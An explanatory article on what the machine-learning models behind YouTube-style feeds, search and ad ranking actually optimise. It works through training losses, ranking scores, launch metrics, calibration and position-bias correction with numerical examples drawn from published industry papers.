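# What the learning algorithms behind feeds, search and recommendations optimise, and what they do not

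## How a web service ranks items and learns from its users

A recommendation system is software that selects and ranks items for a particular user from a stock too large for anyone to look through. The items may be videos, posts, songs, products or advertisements. A search engine does similar work, except that the user types a query. Most large web services now build these systems with machine-learning models, which are programs whose behaviour comes mainly from records of what earlier users did and only partly from rules that engineers wrote.

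People often say that "the algorithm optimises engagement", meaning the actions a service records: clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. Whether this is true depends on which part of the system they mean. YouTube is a useful example because its engineers have published descriptions of its system for ten years. Covington and Adams (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, describe a two-stage design that first finds candidates and then ranks them. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens are All You Need*, describe much newer models for the home page and the suggestions beside each video, in which the two-stage design is still recognisable.

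### From the stock to the page

Suppose a user is watching a video about baking bread, and YouTube has to fill the column of suggestions next to it. YouTube has billions of videos (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025, *PLUM*), and the user will wait a fraction of a second. A model complex enough to evaluate one video well could not evaluate billions in that time. The system therefore works in stages, which *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists as candidate generation, prediction, ranking and re-ranking.

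Candidate generation, or retrieval, uses methods that need little computation to cut the billions of items to a few hundred. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes several that run side by side. One finds videos on the same topic as the bread video, and another finds videos that people have often watched along with it. The proportions differ between services. *GoalRank* (2025) describes a short-video service with over half a billion daily users and tens of millions of videos, where retrieval selects 120 candidates and six of them are shown to the user.

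Much of retrieval uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each stand for a user or an item. Training arranges the lists so that users and items which go together have similar ones. Suppose each list has only two numbers, and the user's is (0.9, 0.1), a sourdough video's is (0.8, 0.3) and a football video's is (0.1, 0.9). A common test of fit is to multiply the matching numbers and add the results. The sourdough video gets 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75 and the football video gets 0.18, so the sourdough video becomes a candidate. Real lists are longer, and nobody decides in advance what each number means. In one example from Li and colleagues, 256 numbers for each of the last 200 videos a user watched come to 51,200 numbers, which is why they compress each list into a short code of a few symbols. In work by He and colleagues, a language model from Google's Gemini family is trained to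 write out the code of a video the user is likely to click, without comparing lists.

A model that needs more computation then predicts what the user would do with each candidate. A model in this sense is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The retrieval model of He and colleagues, for example, has about 4.2 billion parameters and uses about 900 million at a time. The formula's inputs are called features. In YouTube's 2019 ranking model, they included the content of the candidate video, the video now playing, the user's demographic details, the device, the time and the place. The model made a separate prediction for each kind of action: the probability of a click, the probability of a like or a dismissal, and the expected time spent.

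A further formula combines the predictions for each candidate into one number, the ranking score, and the system sorts the candidates by it. The system then applies rules and adjustments. On YouTube, for instance, a re-ranking step can keep near-identical videos from filling the page. Some services also filter candidates before scoring them. The code that X (2026) published for its main feed drops posts from blocked accounts at this earlier stage.

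Some recent systems merge these stages. *Gryphon* (Tikhonovich, 2026) describes a model at the Russian company Yandex that replaced more than fifteen candidate generators and a preliminary ranking stage. In a seven-day test, total listening time did not change by a statistically significant amount. *OneTrans-V2* (2026) describes a single model that does the work of three successive ones. Merging stages simplifies the engineering, but the service still has to predict what a user will do and use that prediction to rank items.

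### From the page to the next model

After displaying the page, the service records what it showed, in which position, and what the user did. This record is called logged feedback. YouTube said in 2021 that it took in more than 80 billion pieces of information a day, which it calls signals.

Engineers turn the log into training examples. Suppose the model predicted a 0.12 chance that the user would click on the sourdough video, and the user clicked, watched for six minutes and left no like. The training example pairs the features at the time of the prediction with labels, which are the outcomes in the log, treated as the right answers: 1 for the click, six minutes for the time spent and 0 for the like. If the service had also shown the football video and the user had skipped it, that would give another example, with a click label of 0. Training adjusts the model's parameters to bring its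 predictions closer to the labels. The sourdough example shifts them very slightly, so that the same features would produce a click prediction a little above 0.12. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent, which works out the direction of the shift and takes a small step that way after each example or small batch.

These services train their models on large amounts of data and update them quickly. The retrieval model that He and colleagues describe trains on roughly 250 million examples every day, and the older model beside it takes in several billion. Wu and colleagues report that the part of YouTube's system that computes the ranking score trains continuously on logs from the past few days. The film and television service Tubi retrains its live ranking model daily to keep up with changes in behaviour, according to *TubiFM* (2026). What a user does tonight can therefore affect how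 the model orders someone else's page tomorrow, although the log can only hold reactions to items that the service chose to show.

### Implicit and explicit feedback

The labels in the bread example all came from the user's ordinary use of the service. Clicks, purchases and dwell time (how long someone stays on an item) are implicit feedback, because the user was not trying to tell the service anything. Explicit feedback is an answer or an instruction, such as a star rating, a survey response or a press of the "Not interested" button. Likes are harder to classify because they express an opinion but are also public gestures made in ordinary use, and services generally log them along with clicks. Kumthekar and colleagues instead divide actions into engagement behaviours, such as clicks and watches, and satisfaction behaviours, such as likes and dismissals.

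Early research on recommendation relied on ratings. *Are We Solving a Well-Defined Problem?* (Sun, 2025) starts from Adomavicius and Tuzhilin's definition of the problem, which assumes a function r(u, i) that gives the usefulness of item i to user u. The system should choose the item with the highest value for each user. Adomavicius and Tuzhilin note that a rating usually stands in for this usefulness. Sun observes that implicit feedback became far more common in later work, where researchers inferred usefulness from actions such as playing a song or booking a hotel.

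The main reason services rely on behaviour rather than explicit feedback is that it supplies more labels. A large model needs a huge number of them, and asking for them takes effort from both the service and its users. Kumthekar and colleagues remark that explicit feedback can hardly grow to the quantity required. People produce behavioural labels simply by using the service, and even a shown item that nobody clicks yields one. Explicit controls also depend on people finding them. In a survey of 300 adult American users for *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), 44 per cent did not know that the "Not interested" button existed.

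Services still use explicit feedback, along with more than one kind of behaviour. YouTube says it learned in 2011 that a click does not mean the user watched the video, and that it added watch time to its signals in 2012. It also uses survey responses, and a YouTube leaflet lists ways for users to remove a recommendation or delete videos from their history.

### Four meanings of "objective"

When engineers talk about a system's objective, they may mean the quantity that training reduces, the score used to sort the page, or the result used to decide whether to release a new version. Users may reasonably take the word to mean their own purpose in opening the app.

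The training loss is the number that gradient descent reduces, usually the error in predicting a user's action on an item the service showed. Engineers define it by choosing which actions to predict and how to score a wrong prediction. The 2019 version of YouTube's ranking model used one formula for yes-or-no actions, such as clicks and likes, and another for quantities, such as time spent. Engineers can also build in their judgement more directly. In a paper by He and colleagues, every click has a "handcrafted reward signal", and clicks with a higher reward count for more in training.

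The loss normally covers one item on one page and what the user did with it over the next few minutes. Engineers can extend this period by choosing a different label. Wu and colleagues train a small network, with about ten thousand parameters, to predict a measure of satisfaction added up over the whole series of pages that follows a click, with later pages counting for less. Gradient descent still reduces the gap between a prediction and a number in the log, but that number now describes more than one page.

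When a user requests a page, the service scores the few hundred candidates for it. Most services compute this ranking score from predicted user actions, using action weights that set how much each prediction counts. In 2019 YouTube's engineers tuned these weights by hand to do well on both engagement and satisfaction. Later they used Bayesian optimisation, an automatic search that uses the results of each trial to choose which settings to try next. They then switched to the small network of Wu and colleagues, first for the suggestions beside a video and afterwards for the home page and Shorts, YouTube's short videos. The engineers still use live experiments to set how much weight secondary goals receive.

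The launch metric is used in a slower process, deciding whether to adopt a new version. A company usually runs an A/B test first, which assigns users at random to the old or new version and compares the two groups on a measure the company chooses, typically over a week or two. When Wu and colleagues first tested their network against the formula then in use, it raised a measure of long-term user satisfaction by 0.21 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.38, and YouTube launched it. The engineers had deliberately made the reward in the training loss resemble the measure used in the test.

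More often the two are separate quantities. Li and colleagues evaluate a retrieval model offline by its loss in predicting the next video, then test it on live users by "Online Satisfied Engagement", a composite of prolonged watch time and positive actions such as likes and saves. Gradient descent does not use this engagement measure, which affects the system through the people who read the test results and choose which version to keep. A test can also track a guardrail metric, which the new version should not make worse. *Beyond Independent Predictions* (2026) reports a 14-day test on the Chinese shopping app Taobao in which the guardrail was a measure of retention, meaning whether users keep coming back.

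The user also has aims, which only the user sets and no log contains. They may concern the next ten minutes (something to laugh at) or the next several years (to speak Spanish, to spend fewer evenings on the phone). *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), on the ranking of short videos, calls the user's true satisfaction unobservable and treats the recorded signals as proxies, measurable quantities that engineers use in place of the one that matters. There are two broad kinds of proxy. A revealed preference is what an observer infers that a user wants from what the user does, such as finishing the bread video. A stated preference is what users say they want to see when asked. YouTube collects both. Beaupré of YouTube, quoted by Search Engine Journal in 2025, said the company tries to understand how viewers feel about the time they spend as well as what they do, and named likes, dislikes and survey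 responses among its evidence.

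## The training loss: what gradient descent minimises

Gradient descent directly minimises the training loss and none of the other quantities that people call the objective. The easiest example to follow is from search advertising, where a model estimates the probability that a user will click on an ad. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes the system Google then used for this, a single-layer model with billions of adjustable numbers. Ranking models have become far more elaborate, but many of them still learn about clicks from the same formula, which is short enough to work through by hand.

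### One step of learning from a click

The model starts from a list of features, x. In the simplest case each feature is a yes-or-no fact about the query, the ad or the user, such as whether the ad contains the word "flour". It has the value 1 if the fact holds and 0 if it does not. Such a list can have billions of entries, of which only hundreds are typically non-zero for any one example. Each feature has a weight, and the weights form a second list, w. The model multiplies every feature by its weight and adds the results to get a score, w·x. A score can be any number, so the sigmoid function converts it to a probability between 0 and 1:

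p = sigmoid(w·x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88, and a score of −4.6 gives 0.01.

The service then shows the ad and records a label y, which is 1 if the user clicks and 0 if not. The log loss measures how bad the prediction was:

loss = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

For each example, one of the two terms is multiplied by zero, so only the other contributes to the loss. If the user clicks, the loss is −ln p, which is 0.105 nats for a prediction of 0.9 and 2.303 nats for a prediction of 0.1. (The nat is the unit when the formula uses natural logarithms.) Confident mistakes produce large losses, such as 6.9 nats for a click to which the model gave one chance in a thousand.

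To lower the loss, the algorithm has to know how it changes when each weight changes. A small change in a weight alters the score, the score alters p, and p alters the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to p is (p − y) / (p(1 − p)), and the slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p). When we multiply the two, p(1 − p) cancels and leaves p − y. The score itself changes by xᵢ for each unit of change in the weight of feature i. The gradient, which is the list of slopes for all the weights, is therefore

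(p − y)x

and the update is

new w = w − η(p − y)x

where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step.

If a model has two weights, both still at 0, and an ad's two features are both 1, the score is 0 and the model predicts a click with probability 0.50. If the user clicks, the gradient is (0.50 − 1) × (1, 1) = (−0.5, −0.5), and with a learning rate of 0.1 the weights become (0.05, 0.05). If the same ad came up again, its score would be 0.1 and the prediction about 0.525, so the loss on another click would be 0.644 nats, down from 0.693. If the user ignores the ad the first time instead, the gradient is (0.5, 0.5), the weights become (−0.05, −0.05) and the next prediction is 0.475. The step is the same size in both cases, and the update does not favour clicks over non-clicks.

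This is online logistic regression. "Online" means that the model learns from each example as it arrives and can then discard it.

### Learning rates for common and rare features

The learning rate controls how far one example can move the weights, and on a search engine no single value works well. Streeter and McMahan (2010), in *Less Regret via Online Conditioning*, imagine a single ad that appears beside the results of many different queries, some of them orders of magnitude more common than others. A rare query needs a fairly large rate, or its weight will never get far from zero. At that rate, a popular query's weight and predictions swing back and forth with every click and non-click. Engineers can't neglect the rare queries, because there are so many of them.

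The solution is to give each feature its own learning rate, which falls as evidence about that feature accumulates:

rate for feature i = α / (β + √(sum of the squared gradients of feature i so far))

Engineers choose the constants α and β. With α = 0.1 and β = 1, a feature whose squared gradients add up to 10,000 has a rate of 0.1/101, or about 0.001. A rare feature whose sum is only 4 has a rate of 0.1/3, or about 0.033, so the same surprising click moves the rare feature's weight more than thirty times as far. The sums also indicate roughly how much the model has learned about each feature, and McMahan and colleagues used them to compute an uncertainty score for every prediction with little extra computation.

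Google tested two otherwise identical models, one with a global learning rate and one with separate learning rates. It compared them by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen clicked ad a higher prediction than a randomly chosen unclicked one. Separate rates reduced the shortfall from a perfect AUC by 11.2 per cent. McMahan and colleagues considered a reduction of 1 per cent large in this setting.

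There is also a theoretical argument for separate rates. Streeter and McMahan measure a learner by its regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed set of weights in hindsight. They construct a family of problems on which regret grows at least as fast as T^(2/3) with a global rate, where T is the number of examples, but only on the order of √T with suitable separate rates. Over a million examples, ignoring constants, that is a regret of 10,000 with a global rate and 1,000 with separate rates. They designed these problems to be hard for a global rate, so Google's test is a better guide to how much separate rates help in practice.

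### Keeping most weights at zero

Google copied its trained model to many data centres, where every non-zero weight took up memory. Most of the possible features were hardly worth storing. In some models, half of the distinct features occurred only once in billions of training examples. Ordinary gradient descent gives each of these rare features a small non-zero weight. Even with a penalty on the size of the weights, a weight almost never lands on exactly zero, because the steps tend to carry it past.

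The method that McMahan and colleagues used, FTRL-Proximal (for "Follow The Proximally Regularized Leader"), recomputes the weights from a running summary of the past. After t examples it chooses the w that minimises

g₁:ₜ·w + ½ Σₛ σₛ‖w − wₛ‖² + λ₁‖w‖₁

The first term contains the sum of all gradients so far and pushes the weights in the direction that would have lowered past losses. The second keeps the new weights close to the earlier ones, with the numbers σₛ set to match the learning rates. The third charges λ₁ for each unit of absolute weight. This looks expensive to solve, but the algorithm needs to store only one number zᵢ for each weight, plus the sum for its learning rate. The solution is

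wᵢ = 0 if |zᵢ| ≤ λ₁, and otherwise wᵢ = −ηᵢ(zᵢ − sign(zᵢ)λ₁)

With λ₁ = 0 this gives exactly the weights of ordinary gradient descent. With a positive λ₁, a weight stays at zero until the accumulated gradients in z exceed λ₁ in absolute value. Suppose λ₁ is 1 and a new feature appears once, on an ad that the user clicked after the model predicted a 0.02 chance of a click. The gradient is −0.98, so z is also −0.98 and the weight remains 0. No yes-or-no feature can pass this threshold on a single example, because p − y always lies between −1 and 1. If more clicks take z to −5 and the learning rate is then 0.05, the weight becomes 0.05 × 4 = 0.2.

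A simpler rule holds each feature's weight at zero until the feature has occurred often enough. When McMahan and colleagues tuned this rule to match the accuracy of FTRL-Proximal, it produced a model with more than three times as many non-zero weights. They also saved memory during training by admitting a feature only after an approximate counter had recorded it more than twice. This cut memory use by 66 per cent and increased the AUC shortfall by only 0.008 per cent.

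### Embedding tables and deep networks

A model with one weight per feature can learn that a particular user clicks often or that a particular video attracts clicks. To learn that the user likes that kind of video, it needs another feature for the combination. Embeddings make most of these hand-made features unnecessary, and the gradient that trains them is closely related to the one above.

The user from earlier, with the embedding (0.9, 0.1), and the sourdough video, with (0.8, 0.3), have a dot product of 0.75. This can serve as the score, which the sigmoid turns into a click probability of 0.679. If the user clicks, p − y is −0.321, and the gradient for each embedding is −0.321 times the other embedding. With a learning rate of 0.1, the user moves to about (0.926, 0.110) and the video to (0.829, 0.303), which raises the predicted probability to 0.690. Each embedding has moved a little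 in the direction of the other. After billions of such steps, users with similar histories have similar embeddings.

A deep network puts several layers of calculation between the embeddings and the final score. The slope calculation still starts with the error p − y, and the chain rule carries it back through the layers to give every parameter a slope. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how these models usually handle their inputs. Continuous quantities such as age go straight into the network, while categories such as user and item identifiers go to embedding tables, which hold one row of numbers for each identifier. Each training step changes the network's weights, but it changes only the table rows for identifiers in the current batch.

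The tables hold nearly all the parameters. Yu and colleagues cite a model at the Chinese video company Kuaishou with more than 100 trillion parameters, which takes over 200 terabytes to store. The central advertising model at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has trillions of parameters in its tables and billions in its network, according to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026). The company trains it on several thousand processors, with user histories of hundreds to tens of thousands of entries. The company uses such long histories partly to avoid designing features by hand, which Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) lists among the drawbacks of earlier designs. Meta (2025) describes how it passes on what the model has learned to its other advertising models.

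When there are more identifiers than the tables can hold, engineers commonly use hashing, which assigns identifiers to rows by formula, so that some unrelated users or videos share a row. McMahan and colleagues found that they could not use hashing to reduce their model below several billion features without a visible loss of accuracy. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Monolith*, reported a similar result at ByteDance, the company that developed TikTok. They hashed a public set of film ratings so that about 8 per cent of user identifiers and 3 per cent of film identifiers collided, and the AUC was lower than when each identifier had a separate row. Their own system gives each identifier it admits its own row. It saves space by leaving out identifiers that have appeared only a few times and deleting those that have long been inactive.

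All these parameters can add less than one might expect. *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) finds that in many cases the best predictors are two simple numbers: how often the user has engaged with similar content, and how often other users have engaged with the item. It finds embeddings and neural networks most useful for new kinds of content, which have little history to count.

### Predicting watch time

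A model can also be trained to predict watch time instead of clicks. The ranking model in the 2016 YouTube system of Covington and Adams did this with a modified log loss. In training, each video that the user clicked is weighted by the number of seconds watched, and each video shown without a click has a weight of one. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, a blog post, derives the method step by step.

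Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times and gets 10 clicks, each followed by 300 seconds of viewing. Each click is weighted by the seconds watched, so the clicks have a total weight of 3,000. The 990 non-clicks each have a weight of 1, for a total of 990. Logistic regression fits the odds, which are the total weight of the positive examples divided by that of the negative ones, here 3,000/990 = 3.03. This is close to the average watch time per showing, which is 3,000/1,000 = 3 seconds. YouTube therefore skips the sigmoid and ranks videos by the odds, e^(w·x).

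The approximation is accurate only when clicks are rare. In general, the odds equal the average watch time divided by (1 − p), where p is the click probability. In the blog post's simulation with a click rate of 0.1 per cent, the fitted value and the true average were both 0.058. With a click rate of 50 per cent, the fitted value was 12.6 and the true average was 6.3.

This kind of error can change the order in which videos appear. Suppose users click video A half the time and then watch for 120 seconds, an average of 60 seconds per showing. They click video B one time in ten and then watch for 800 seconds, an average of 80 seconds per showing. The method gives A a value of 120 and B a value of about 89, so it ranks A first although B would bring more viewing. The error favours videos that people click often. It can arise without anyone at YouTube intending it, because the formula is used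 outside the conditions for which it holds.

### Several predictions from one model

According to *UniRank* (2026), ranking models are traditionally trained to minimise a log loss on each new impression (one showing of one item to one user), typically to predict clicks. The model takes the user's past actions as input, and only the new impression has a label. *Exploratory creative pre-ranking* (October 2026), which describes an advertising system, still calls the system's most accurate deployed model a deep click-through-rate model "of the now-standard kind".

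Many services now train a single network to make several predictions. The model behind Google Discover, a feed of articles, videos and posts from across the web, makes eleven. Some predict positive actions such as clicks, and others predict negative ones such as dismissals (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Heterogeneous Ranking in Industrial-Scale Recommender Systems*). Each prediction has its own log loss, and the training loss is a weighted sum of these losses. The weights determine how much an error in predicting dismissals matters compared with an error in predicting clicks. They are separate from the action weights that later turn the predictions into a ranking score.

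The Discover team adds a second kind of loss, which compares pairs of items that the same user was shown in the same session. If item i got a positive response and item j did not, and the model's scores for them are sᵢ and sⱼ, the pair contributes

ln(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

The pairwise loss is 0.693 when the scores are equal, 0.127 when the right item is ahead by 2, and 2.127 when it is behind by 2. Adding the same amount to every score leaves this loss unchanged, so minimising it can correct the order of the items but not a predicted chance of 3 per cent that should have been 6. The log loss penalises that kind of error, and a constant between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the two losses.

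Other companies choose different sets of labels. *OneModel* (2026), from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, covers clicks, likes, comments, follows, hides, saves to a collection and time on the page. The Disney+ home page has fewer kinds of action to learn from, and its model in *DRanker* (2026) produces only an engagement score and an expected length of engagement for each title.

### Training that continues after launch

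A model trained only once gets worse as new items arrive and people's interests change. Liu and colleagues built Monolith to keep training a model while it serves users. Training begins with a single pass through stored data, called batch training. Once the model is live, one stream carries the features of each request and another carries users' actions. A program called a joiner matches the two by a unique key to make training examples. Because someone may buy a product days after seeing it, the joiner keeps recent features in memory and moves older ones to disk until the matching actions arrive.

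One group of machines updates the parameters and another answers users, so the new values have to be copied from the first group to the second. Copying a model of several terabytes every minute would be impractical. Only a small part of the embedding tables changes in a short period, so Monolith sends just the changed rows, at intervals of minutes. If 100,000 identifiers change in a minute and each has a list of 1,024 numbers, that comes to about 400 megabytes. The network's own weights change more slowly, and Monolith sends them once a day, when traffic is lowest. Between these daily updates, the service combines new embeddings with an older network, which caused no noticeable loss in performance.

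Liu and colleagues tested how much the interval between model updates matters on seven days of public advertising data, using five days for batch training and two to simulate live traffic. Without updates, the model's AUC stayed at about 79.4 per cent. The average AUC was 79.66 per cent with updates about every five hours, 79.78 with hourly updates and 79.80 with half-hourly updates. Most of the gain came from moving from no updates to one about every five hours, and moving from hourly to half-hourly updates added very little.

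They also ran a live A/B test on an advertising model. Over seven days, online training improved AUC by 14 to 18 per cent over batch training. This gain is so much larger than in the simulation that the conditions can hardly have been the same. The size of the gain must depend heavily on how stale the batch model was and how fast the ads changed. The live test also measured predictive accuracy, and AUC alone does not show how many more ads people clicked.

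Yu and colleagues, one of whom works at ByteDance, report that more than 10 per cent of the embedding parameters in one of the company's production models change within ten minutes. Sending a tenth of a 200-terabyte table over a 100-gigabit-per-second network takes over 26 minutes, by which time the values are out of date. They therefore do some of the training on the machines that serve users, whose ordinary processors are mostly idle. This improved accuracy by 0.04 to 0.24 per cent over methods that send only the changes.

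Some systems update their models less often than every few minutes. Disney+ retrains its model several times a week on several months of viewing, presumably because a catalogue of films and series changes much more slowly than short videos or ads do. The advertising system in *SIDE* (2025) used 29 billion examples for its initial training and schedules further training jobs for the models that supply its inputs. *RankUp* (2026) describes training new models from scratch on 18 months of logs to predict conversions (purchases and other results that an advertiser wants) for ads in Tencent's messaging app Weixin. Kuaishou, by contrast, has trained one of its ranking models incrementally on years of logs. *Rethinking Multi-objective Ranking Ensemble in Recommender System* (2026) explains that such models usually go through streaming data only once, both to save computation and because a second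 pass risks overfitting, where a model memorises its examples and predicts new ones less well.

### Why the loss rewards accuracy rather than clicks

All this machinery reduces prediction error, and it is worth being exact about what that means. Suppose users click on an item with true probability π, and the model predicts q. The average log loss over many showings is

−π ln q − (1 − π) ln(1 − q)

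The slope of the expected loss with respect to q is (q − π) / (q(1 − q)). This is negative when q is below π and positive when q is above it, so the loss is lowest at q = π. For an item that 1 per cent of users click, a prediction of 1 per cent gives an expected loss of 0.056 nats. Predicting 0.5 per cent gives 0.058, predicting 2 per cent gives 0.059, and predicting 10 per cent gives 0.127.

The individual updates also cancel out when the prediction equals the click rate. If the prediction is 0.01, a click raises the score in proportion to 0.99 and a non-click lowers it in proportion to 0.01. In a hundred showings with one click, the increases total 1 × 0.99 and the decreases total 99 × 0.01. These are equal, so the prediction stays at 0.01.

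On a feed where users click 1 per cent of items, a model that predicts the correct probability has an expected loss of 0.056 nats per item. On a feed where they click half the items, such a model has an expected loss of 0.693. The second feed gets fifty times as many clicks, but its loss is twelve times as high. If a lower training loss meant more engagement, the second feed would have the lower loss. The loss rises with uncertainty about the outcome, so a feed on which users clicked 99 per cent of items would also have a loss of 0.056.

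For this reason engineers rarely compare raw losses between different sets of data. McMahan and colleagues note that click rates vary by country, query and time of day, and that the lowest achievable loss varies with them, so they looked only at relative changes on identical data. Meta measures model quality by normalised entropy, which usually means the log loss divided by the loss from always predicting the average click rate. If half the items on a service have a click rate of 1 per cent and half 3 per cent, predicting 2 per cent for everything gives a loss of 0.0980, and predicting each rate correctly gives 0.0954. The perfect model therefore has a normalised entropy of about 0.97. A reduction in loss of about 3 per cent can thus be the whole gap between a model that predicts the same rate for every item and one that predicts every rate correctly.

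### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if, among the cases where it predicts a click probability of p, the share of clicks is close to p. If users click 2 per cent of items, a model that predicts 2 per cent for every item is well calibrated on average but useless for ranking. AUC measures only whether clicked items get higher predictions than unclicked ones, so it does not change if every prediction is twice as high as it should be. A low log loss requires both good calibration and good ranking.

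Ad auctions combine predicted click probabilities with bids, so the predictions need to be calibrated. Suppose an auction ranks ads by bid times click probability. One advertiser bids $2 with a true click probability of 2 per cent, worth 4 cents per showing, and another bids $1 with a probability of 3 per cent, worth 3 cents. If the model predicts twice the true probability for the second ad's category, that ad appears to be worth 6 cents and wins. Google added a correction layer after the model to reduce such errors. The simplest form replaces the predicted probability p with γpᵏ, with γ and k fitted to past clicks, and a more flexible form fits a curve that never falls. McMahan and colleagues aimed for good calibration on many slices of the data, since errors in two countries can cancel in the total. They warned that they had no theoretical guarantee of the corrections' effect, because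 the predictions influence which ads appear and therefore which clicks come in.

Preparing the training data can also upset calibration. Clicks are rare, and engineers often discard most of the unclicked examples to save computation. If the true click rate is 1 per cent and they keep one unclicked example in ten, about 9 per cent of the remaining examples are clicks, and the model will learn to predict that rate. Google kept all queries with at least one click and a fraction r of the others, then multiplied the loss on those others by 1/r to restore the original average. Monolith corrects the scores when it serves users. In this example it would subtract ln 10, about 2.3, from every score, and the prediction would return to 1 per cent.

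### Where the pursuit of clicks comes in

The service wants clicks, and that aim enters through the ranking score, which uses the click model's predictions to order items. The same model could be used to list the items least likely to be clicked first, without any change to its training loss.

Training a model to predict an action does not by itself make a feed encourage that action. Google Discover trains its model to predict dismissals with the same log loss that it uses for clicks, and Xiaohongshu does the same for hides. Engineers decide outside the loss how the feed uses these predictions, and they can have it rank an item lower when the model predicts a dismissal. In Google's advertising system, this separation was deliberate. McMahan and colleagues valued calibrated predictions partly because such predictions let engineers improve the auction and the learning system independently.

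In online learning theory, the regret that Streeter and McMahan analyse compares a learner's loss with that of the best fixed weights on the same sequence of examples. Their guarantees hold for any sequence, so a learner can have low regret even on a feed that bores every user. Each gradient step likewise treats the example as fixed and changes the weights only to improve the prediction for it. The predictions do affect which examples arrive later, but whether that gives a system an incentive to change its users is a separate question.

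The loss is still not neutral, because engineers choose the labels. A ranking formula cannot take account of something that no model predicts, and a service that trains only on clicks and watch time has no data on which hours its users were glad to have spent. In PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, YouTube's Beaupré says the company does not want to assume that all time is valuable. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime", and trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. That model's loss still rewards accurate predictions, but of a quantity closer to what the company says it cares about.

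The separation is less clean in some newer systems. The advertising system in *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) goes further than the weighted clicks of *PLUM*. It alternates between learning from what users did and reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to propose ads with a high estimated value, such as expected revenue. *TAGR* (2026) describes a comparable arrangement for Kuaishou's live-stream advertising, which serves more than 400 million people a day. There, a second model estimates engagement and commercial value, and the first model learns from those estimates. When these models learn from the value estimates, accurate prediction is no longer the goal, and the company's aims are part of the training loss.

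## User feedback as data: clicks depend on what was shown

A model that predicts clicks accurately has learned how users responded to the pages they saw, which were not a fair sample of what they might have liked. Users can click only on items that the service showed them. They look at the top of a list more than the bottom, and they spend longer on a long video than on a short one they like just as much. A model trained on the raw log therefore learns the service's earlier choices along with its users' tastes.

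### Items nobody saw and items nobody looked at

Suppose YouTube's model underestimates how much the user watching the bread video would enjoy football, and so never shows that user a football video. The log then contains no example that could correct the estimate, so the mistake does not raise the training loss. Researchers call this selection bias, and collecting more data in the same way does not reduce it.

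With position bias the log does contain an example, but a misleading one. A click label of 0 can mean that the user looked at an item and did not want it, or that the user never looked at it. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, separate these cases with an examination model:

chance of a click at place k = pₖ × r

Here pₖ is the chance that a user examines place k, and r is the chance that the user clicks on the item after examining it. In the simplest version, users click on an item exactly when they examine it and find it relevant, so r is the share of users who find it relevant.

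Say a service shows video A in place 1, which users examine 80 per cent of the time, and video B in place 2, which they examine 40 per cent of the time. In 1,000 showings, A gets 160 clicks and B gets 120. The raw click rates are 0.16 for A and 0.12 for B, so A looks better. But users examined A about 800 times and B about 400 times. The corrected rates are 160/800 = 0.20 for A and 120/400 = 0.30 for B, so B is more attractive.

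This correction is called inverse-propensity weighting, where the propensity is the examination probability. It divides each click by the propensity at its place, so a click on A counts as 1.25 clicks and a click on B as 2.5. A click at place k happens with probability pₖr and counts as 1/pₖ, so the average contribution per showing is r at every place. Only clicked items enter the sum, so engineers do not have to decide what a missing click means. Joachims and colleagues apply the same weights in training, so clicks lower on the page have more influence on the model.

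### Estimating how often users look

A click log does not record where users looked, but engineers can estimate how often users examine each place by moving items around. If they sometimes put video A in place 2, then under the examination model it would get 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 80 clicks per thousand showings there, instead of 160 in place 1. Since the video is the same, users must examine place 2 half as often as place 1. Engineers need only these ratios, because multiplying every propensity by the same constant does not change the order of the corrected rates.

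Joachims and colleagues corrected click data for the position of each result on a search engine for scientific articles. For seven days they swapped the top result with one from a random place among the first 21, and found that the least examined places got about 12 per cent as much attention as the top. They then trained one ranking model with the correction and one without it on 21 days of clicks, about 7,200 in total. For each query, they mixed both models' results into a single list and counted which model's results users clicked more. The corrected model won on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102. Against the site's hand-tuned ranking, it won on 87, lost on 48 and tied on 83.

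The correction matters more as a service grows and collects more clicks. In a simulation with artificial clicks on hand-judged search results, the uncorrected model hardly improved with more clicks, because its errors came from bias rather than a shortage of data. The corrected model kept improving and approached the quality of a model trained on the complete human judgements.

### Assumptions and variance

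The correction is only as accurate as the examination model. It assumes that every relevant item has some chance of being examined, and that this chance depends only on the item's place, not on the query, the thumbnail or the neighbouring items. If users actually examined place 2 in the example 60 per cent of the time, B's corrected rate would be 120/600 = 0.20 and the two videos would tie.

The basic model also assumes that once a user has examined an item, its position does not affect whether they click on it. Trust bias violates this assumption, since people judge a result to be better because it is at the top. Joachims and colleagues suggest letting the click probability depend on position as well, which gives engineers more to estimate. Random mistaken clicks do less harm. They change the estimates, but with enough data the best ranking stays the same, as long as users click on relevant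 items more often than on irrelevant ones and the error rates do not vary with position.

Even with the right propensities, the corrected estimates are noisier. Suppose B were so far down the page that users examined it only 2 per cent of the time. With r still at 0.30, a thousand showings would bring six clicks on average, and each would count as 50. Two extra clicks by chance would raise the estimate from 0.30 to 0.40. The standard error would be about 0.12, compared with 0.026 in place 2.

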